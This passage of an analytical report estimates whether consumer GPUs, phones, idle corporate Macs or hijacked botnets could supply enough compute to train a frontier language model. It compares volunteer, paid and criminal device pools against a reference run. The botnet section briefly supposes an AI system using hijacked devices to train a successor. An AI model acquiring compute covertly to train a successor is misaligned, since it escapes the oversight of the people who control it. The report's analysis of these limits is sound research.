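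Data centres are far from this limit, which Epoch AI calls the "latency wall" and calculates for tensor parallelism. Assuming a delay of 9 microseconds, 120 layers, 4-million-token batches and three months of training, Epoch AI puts the limit at about 2e31 FLOP. Phones would run into it much sooner. With a delay of 50 milliseconds, 63-million-token batches and 100 days of training, the same formula gives about 1.5e26 FLOP, less than a third of the reference run (author's arithmetic). Under this limit, doubling the length of the run doubles the largest possible model and so quadruples the compute, as long as the batch size and the number of layers stay the same.

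### Reaching an old frontier

A pool that can't match the newest models may still reach the level of older ones, because the compute needed for a given level of ability falls every year. People often call this algorithmic progress, though better training data may account for much of it. Estimates of how fast it happens differ enormously:

| Source | Yearly fall in compute for the same ability |
|---|---|
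| Gundlach | 1.6-fold, with data and model size fixed |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold |
| Epoch AI | best guess 10-fold, 80% interval 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold, for catching up with existing models |

The lowest figure comes from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*. The range of 2 to 6, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats, comes from a 2024 study of the early stage of training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* tries to include post-training as well. Its writer, Anson Ho, warns that his guess might change from one day to the next, because public data on training compute is scarce and the statistical methods rest on doubtful assumptions. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), follows the most compute-efficient models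 at each level of ability between 2023 and 2025. Developers of such models can learn from stronger existing ones, for example by training on their output. A pool trying to catch up would do the same, so the higher figures have some relevance here, though good benchmark results may exaggerate the real gains.

Whichever rate is right, a slow pool would finish sooner if it delayed its start. At 9e17 FLOP/s, matching Grok 4 with 2025 methods would take 18 years. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the pool could wait 2.7 years, then train for 11 months, and finish after 3.6 years in total. The next table shows how many years after mid-2025 each pool could match Grok 4 if its speed stays the same and it starts at the time that gives the earliest finish (author's arithmetic).

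| Pool | 1.6-fold a year | 3-fold | 10-fold | 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B run | 16 | 7.8 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Covenant-72B run, estimated | 12 | 5.8 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Covenant AI's network, Epoch AI's figure | 6.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Folding@home at its peak | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

The right-hand columns are probably too optimistic for small pools. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, tested important innovations from that period and could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, even after allowing for innovations it hadn't tested. Much of the remainder appears only in large runs, because some innovations save a larger share of the compute as runs grow. The paper extrapolates from very small experiments, so the exact size of this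 effect is uncertain.

Covenant-72B, which was trained over the internet, shows a compute saving of only about 1.2-fold a year over LLaMA-2-70B, a model about two and a half years older (author's arithmetic). That is slower than any column in the table. The figure includes any quality lost by training over the internet, and two models are too few to establish a rate. But it suggests that internet training projects don't automatically match the best-funded companies' gains, perhaps because those companies spend heavily on training data they don't share.

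Falling compute requirements would also ease the other problems of home hardware. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model that needs a tenth of the compute has about a third of the parameters and trains on about a third of the text. It fits on about a third as many cards, so signals pass through fewer cards in sequence, and replicas send less data in each exchange.

Frontier models, meanwhile, keep improving. If the compute needed to match a given model falls threefold a year, a pool as fast as Folding@home could match Grok 4 in early 2028. But if frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs by then would use nearly 80 times as much compute as Grok 4 did, with the same improved methods.

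## Whether enough devices could be gathered, by consent or by hijacking

The reference run needs 5.4 million RTX 4090-class cards for eight hours a day, before allowing for replicas learning less efficiently. An organiser could ask for volunteers, pay owners or find a company that already has many idle machines. Criminals have also hijacked millions of household devices.

### What volunteers have managed

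Folding@home is the most encouraging precedent. The project divides protein simulations into separate jobs that home PCs download, work on for hours and send back. It grew enormously in spring 2020, when it began studying the coronavirus. Epoch AI notes that its peak of 2.43e18 FLOP/s exceeded the combined speed of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers at the time. At that speed, it would roughly match GPT-4's training compute in 100 days.

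That peak is slightly overstated because it counts the operations an ordinary PC processor would need for the same work, and a graphics card can perform some functions in one step that take such a processor several. The project's scientists later gave a more cautious estimate of about 1e18 FLOP/s, from roughly 280,000 graphics cards and 4.8 million processor cores working at once. A hundred days at that rate gives 8.6e24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold.

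Graphics cards have improved since then. If 280,000 RTX 4090-class cards ran day and night at 20% utilisation, they would deliver 9e18 FLOP/s, about 15% of what the reference run needs. A training project would therefore need more than six times as many cards as Folding@home had at its peak, all of them top models. The volunteers of 2020 had mostly ordinary cards, which averaged less than 4e12 FLOP/s each (author's arithmetic).

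Folding@home's surge didn't last either, and within a few years its speed seems to have fallen to at most a few per cent of the peak. The project could keep running because its jobs don't depend on each other, so a PC that leaves delays only its own. A language model in training would lose whole layers if most of its machines left.

People also had an unusually good reason to join in 2020. It's hard to say how many would join to train a language model, because the internet training projects haven't really tested this. Pluralis quickly filled its 60 places, which shows some demand but not that millions of owners would take part.

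### What payment has bought

Bitcoin shows how much hardware a financial reward can attract. Its miners compete to guess a number, and the network pays the winner in new coins. Epoch AI estimates that the network's mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, based on one mining company's cost of $30 million for every 1e18 guesses per second and a network total of 943 times that rate.

The network also pays participants about 450 new coins a day. At an assumed price of $80,000 each, that is $13 billion a year, enough to cover the estimated cost of training Grok 4 every two weeks (author's arithmetic). A training project would have to find a comparable source of money, or persuade contributors to accept tokens that might become valuable later. Covenant AI paid its participants through a blockchain and still attracted too few to keep to its original schedule.

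Epoch AI's range of 30- to 3,000-fold growth, based on Folding@home and Bitcoin, depends heavily on the starting point. It fits a network of about 1e17 FLOP/s, close to the speed the Covenant-72B run seems to have achieved. Epoch AI reports 9e17 FLOP/s for Covenant AI's network, and from there, matching Folding@home would take only about 3-fold growth and matching Bitcoin about 330-fold (author's arithmetic). The reference run needs 64-fold growth from 9e17 FLOP/s, which is far more than Folding@home's volunteer network supports but well within the range of Bitcoin's paid one.

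Bitcoin miners, however, bought their machines for mining. The closest thing to a market for idle hardware is a platform like Salad, a Utah company that pays people for the use of their PCs. According to Tom's Hardware, Salad lists more than 60,000 daily active consumer graphics cards. If all of them were in the RTX 4090's class and worked eight hours a day at 20% utilisation, they would produce 5.5e24 FLOP in 100 days. The reference run needs 90 times as many cards of that class, or nearly 500 times as many average cards (author's arithmetic).

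HotHardware's *Get Paid To Run AI* reports that FAR Labs, a newer company, wants to use an estimated 3 billion idle graphics processors. That is 20 times the number of gaming PCs assumed earlier, so the estimate presumably includes phones and the basic graphics processors built into office computers.

These platforms rent the cards out for inference, so a training project has to outbid inference customers. Peck's *Study finds consumer GPUs can cut AI inference costs* describes tests in which clusters of RTX 4090s reached 62 to 78% of the throughput of H100 hardware. The study comes from io.net, which sells access to such clusters, so it probably shows them at their best. Still, consumer cards do much better at inference than at training over the internet, and an owner who wants money would sensibly choose the inference customer.

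### What the electricity costs

An RTX 4090 is rated at 450 W. *Cost to run a NVIDIA RTX 4090 (24GB)*, from the hobby site HomelabWatts, lists a draw of up to 400 W under load and an average US electricity price of 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 400 W, the card costs about $50 a month running continuously and $16 at eight hours a day.

The total for the reference run depends mostly on utilisation, since a card that waits for the network half the time takes twice as long to do the same work. The table's figures are based on cards drawing full power throughout, which overstates the bill somewhat at low utilisation. They exclude the rest of the PC and, for the H100s, cooling and other equipment (author's arithmetic).

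| Hardware | Utilisation | Electricity | Cost at 17 cents per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips, 700 W each | 40% | 0.24 TWh | $41 million |
| RTX 4090 cards, 400 W each | 30% | 1.2 TWh | $200 million |
| RTX 4090 cards, 400 W each | 20% | 1.7 TWh | $300 million |
| The same, with Epoch AI's penalty for many replicas | 20% | about 10 TWh | $1.7 billion |

An owner who lends a graphics card for eight hours a day over 100 days uses 320 kWh, or about $54 of electricity, which is a small donation per person. In winter, the heat from the PC offsets part of the cost by warming the room.

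Renting cards from their owners looks like a poor business. The run takes about 4.3 billion card-hours at 20% utilisation. To spend no more than the $490 million that Grok 4's training is thought to have cost, the organiser can pay at most 11 cents per card-hour. Nearly 7 cents of that goes to electricity, leaving the owner about $11 a month before accounting for wear and the power used by the rest of the PC.

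Even that small profit disappears if training on many separate replicas takes more than about 1.7 times as much compute as a centralised run, because the organiser's 11 cents then no longer cover the electricity. Epoch AI's rule gives nearly 6 times for a pool of this size, and the lower estimate based on larger models gives about 2.4 (author's arithmetic). So borrowed gaming cards could be cheaper than a data centre if their owners donate the electricity, but probably not if the organiser has to pay for it.

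A phone drawing 5 W for eight hours a night uses 4 kWh in 100 days, which costs its owner less than a dollar, although chargers waste some power and wireless ones waste more. But the reference run would need two to four billion phones, which at that rate would use 8 to 16 TWh in total.

Slower phones and battery wear would give owners better reasons to refuse than the electricity bill. Phones have no fans, so they slow down when they get hot, and lithium batteries age faster when they are warm and fully charged, as they would be in a phone working on its charger all night. Training on battery power would be worse, because a night's work takes 40 Wh, or two to three full charges. A hundred nights would use up 200 to 270 charge cycles, and a typical phone battery lasts 500 to 1,000 cycles before it loses a fifth of its capacity.

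### Idle machines with a single owner

A company that owns many computers doesn't have to recruit strangers, and two such companies have described how they use idle Macs. *Minions* (Li, Flint and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Apple uses internally. A server divides a job into pieces, and idle Macs fetch them, process them on their GPUs and return the results. Each working Mac reports to the server every five minutes. If one goes to sleep or its user needs it back, another Mac takes over the unfinished piece. Some jobs that had waited more than ten hours for Apple's central processors could often start within minutes on idle Macs.

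Minions only runs models that are already trained. Its designers list training as future work and suggest that Macs across many organisations, or around the world, might one day form a shared pool. One obstacle is that even inside Apple, some teams worried about confidential data on machines outside their group, which limited participation. The paper gives the infrastructure cost as zero, but Tom's Hardware's *Apple researchers turn idle Macs into a virtual GPU cloud with ‘Minions’* points out that this leaves out electricity and hardware wear.

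Skywalker Sound, the film sound studio, has trained models on its Macs. It owns more than 200 powerful Mac Studios and estimates that at least 100 of them sit idle for 12 hours a night. *MCCL* (Sasso, Fiegel and colleagues, 2026) describes software that averages gradients between these machines over the studio's own network. An image model with 113.5 million parameters trained 23 times as fast on 24 Macs as on one. Most of the communication happened while the GPUs were still calculating, so it added very little time to each step.

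Sasso and colleagues found that 5.5 Macs match one A100, so the 100 idle Macs match about 18 A100s at night. They value that at $200,000 a year in cloud rental, not counting electricity or time lost when artists need their machines back.

That is a real saving for a studio, but it is little compute by the standards of large language models. In a test of large matrix multiplications, a Mac reached 1.5e13 FLOP/s. At that speed, 100 Macs working 12 hours a night would produce 6.5e21 FLOP in 100 days, about a tenth of what INTELLECT-1 needed. The reference run would take 7.7 million Macs (author's arithmetic).

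The studio's Macs also exchange data at 10 gigabits per second, over a network that homes don't have. Each step of the image model took about 1.3 seconds there. On a 60-megabit home upload link, sending the same gradients would take nearly two minutes per step, around 90 times as long as the whole step at the studio (author's arithmetic). The Macs do have excellent memory capacity. With 128 GB each, 84 of them could hold the training state of a 671-billion-parameter model, which would take about 450 gaming cards.

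Another way to get a homeowner's consent is to supply the computer. Scientific American's *Could the next AI data center be attached to your house?* describes XFRA, a project to install units with 16 Nvidia processors at people's homes. Each unit draws 12.5 kW, so about 8,000 of them would use as much power as a 100-megawatt data centre. If each processor is as fast as an H100, the reference run needs 9,100 units (author's arithmetic). That would require recruiting far fewer people than the 5.4 million gamers, but the hardware is new and expensive, not idle equipment that people already own.

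### How large the biggest botnets are

A botnet is a group of devices that someone controls without their owners' knowledge. The largest recent ones consist mainly of cheap TV boxes and similar Android devices. Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) counts more than 10 million devices in BADBOX 2.0 and calls it the largest known botnet of connected TVs. An earlier version, found in 2023, had at least 74,000, according to Help Net Security's *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners’ home internet* (2026).

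Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) covers another botnet, XCPE. Google and its partners cut it off from 1.3 million TV boxes and expected the operation to cut its access to more than 10 million other devices. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) estimates that the NetNut network had at least 2 million devices. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* reports more than 3 million devices in four botnets as of March 2026, mostly hardware such as video recorders, webcams and Wi-Fi routers.

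The table uses the 6e10 FLOP/s of a TV-box chip for every device, which is probably too high for webcams and routers. It also assumes that all the devices run constantly at peak speed and lose no time to communication (author's arithmetic).

| Botnet | Devices | Combined peak, in H100s | Time for the reference run |
|---|---|---|---|
| BADBOX 2.0 | 10 million | 600 | 26 years |
| XCPE, TV boxes only | 1.3 million | 78 | 200 years |
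| XCPE, with the other devices | 11.3 million | 680 | 23 years |
| Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad together | 3 million | 180 | 88 years |
| NetNut | 2 million | 120 | 130 years |

Adding the rows together would count some devices several times. Google found NetNut plug-ins made for large botnets such as BADBOX 2.0, and it says proxy operators depend on overlapping botnets and constantly resell access to them.

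Ten million hijacked TV boxes have a combined peak speed equal to about 75 data-centre servers with eight H100s each. To finish the reference run in 100 days, a botnet would need nearly a billion boxes, which is about as many TV boxes and smart TVs as there seem to be in the world. This limit applies whether the boxes are controlled by a criminal gang, a government or an AI system trying to train a successor.

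Hijacked PCs would be a more serious resource. In 2024 US authorities shut down 911 S5, which the FBI director called "likely the world's largest botnet ever" in the U.S. Justice Department's *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested*. According to the indictment quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Justice Department Took Down the 911 S5 Botnet* (2024), the botnet included millions of home Windows computers and more than 19 million internet addresses, collected between 2014 and 2022. The addresses are not a count of computers, since a home's address can change many times in eight years.

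Suppose the botnet controlled 2 million PCs at once, each as fast as the ordinary computers in the earlier estimates. Their combined peak would equal that of 4,000 H100s, nearly seven times the peak of BADBOX 2.0 from a fifth as many devices. Running eight hours a day at 20% utilisation, they would need 59 years to complete the reference run and 14 months to reach the EU's threshold. Even 19 million PCs, an impossible number, would need more than six years for the reference run (author's arithmetic). Real PCs would take longer, because machines with little memory and slow connections would fall far short of 20% utilisation.

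### Why botnets relay traffic instead of training models

Botnet operators mostly sell their victims' internet connections. Customers pay to route traffic through a home so that it seems to come from an ordinary household. A slow chip on a home connection works as well for this as a fast one. ThaiCERT's *New “Kimwolf” Botnet Enslaves Over 1.8 Million Android TVs* (2025) reports that more than 96% of the commands sent to Kimwolf's devices turned them into such relays. The boxes in BADBOX 3.0 also play hidden video ads and generated about 40 billion ad requests a day at the operation's peak, according to Help Net Security.

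The other common use of botnets is to overwhelm a website with traffic. The four botnets in the U.S. Justice Department's case launched attacks of about 30 terabits per second, which takes only 10 megabits per second from each of 3 million devices (author's arithmetic). The devices don't need much memory or wait for each other's results, and losing a thousand of them weakens the attack only slightly.

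Training differs in all these respects. A TV box with 1 GB of memory to spare can hold about 62 million parameters during training, so a single copy of the reference model would need about 33,000 boxes. If 1% of them dropped out every hour, the copy would lose a box about every 11 seconds, which is less than the time allowed for one training step.

The traffic would be hard to hide. Such a box does about 12,000 FLOP for every byte it uploads, by the square-root rule for small pieces of a matrix. At full speed it would upload 5 MB per second, two-thirds of a typical home's upload capacity, and download just as much. Ten million boxes would together upload 400 terabits per second, more than 13 times the traffic of the record attacks, and would have to sustain that for 26 years (author's arithmetic). Families would notice that their video calls had stopped working, and internet providers would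 almost certainly notice the traffic.

A fast PC would need less traffic per operation, but its owner would be more likely to notice the computation. A gaming card running at full load for eight hours a day makes noise, slows down games and adds about $16 a month to the electricity bill. A TV box adds well under a dollar but contributes a few ten-thousandths as much computing power.

There isn't much money in it either. The estimates for Grok 4 imply a price of about $2 per H100-hour. A TV box has roughly a 17,000th of an H100's peak speed, so at the same price its computing is worth about $1 a year, even if none is wasted (author's arithmetic). An operator with 10 million boxes could instead rent 600 H100s for around $10 million a year and avoid nearly all the problems of slow connections and unreliable machines.

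A hijacked pool might not survive long enough to finish a training run. ThaiCERT reported on the Kimwolf botnet in December 2025, and by March 2026 the authorities had seized domains and servers used to control it. Research published in January had already led many proxy companies to secure their networks, which broke the botnet into much smaller pieces, according to Krebs on Security. Other networks have lasted longer. 911 S5 ran for about eight years, and the Google Threat Intelligence Group has seen operators replace lost devices by buying capacity from competitors. That works well for sellers of internet addresses, since their customers don't care which home their traffic passes through. A training run, however, would have to load the model onto the new devices and repeat any work the lost ones hadn't shared.
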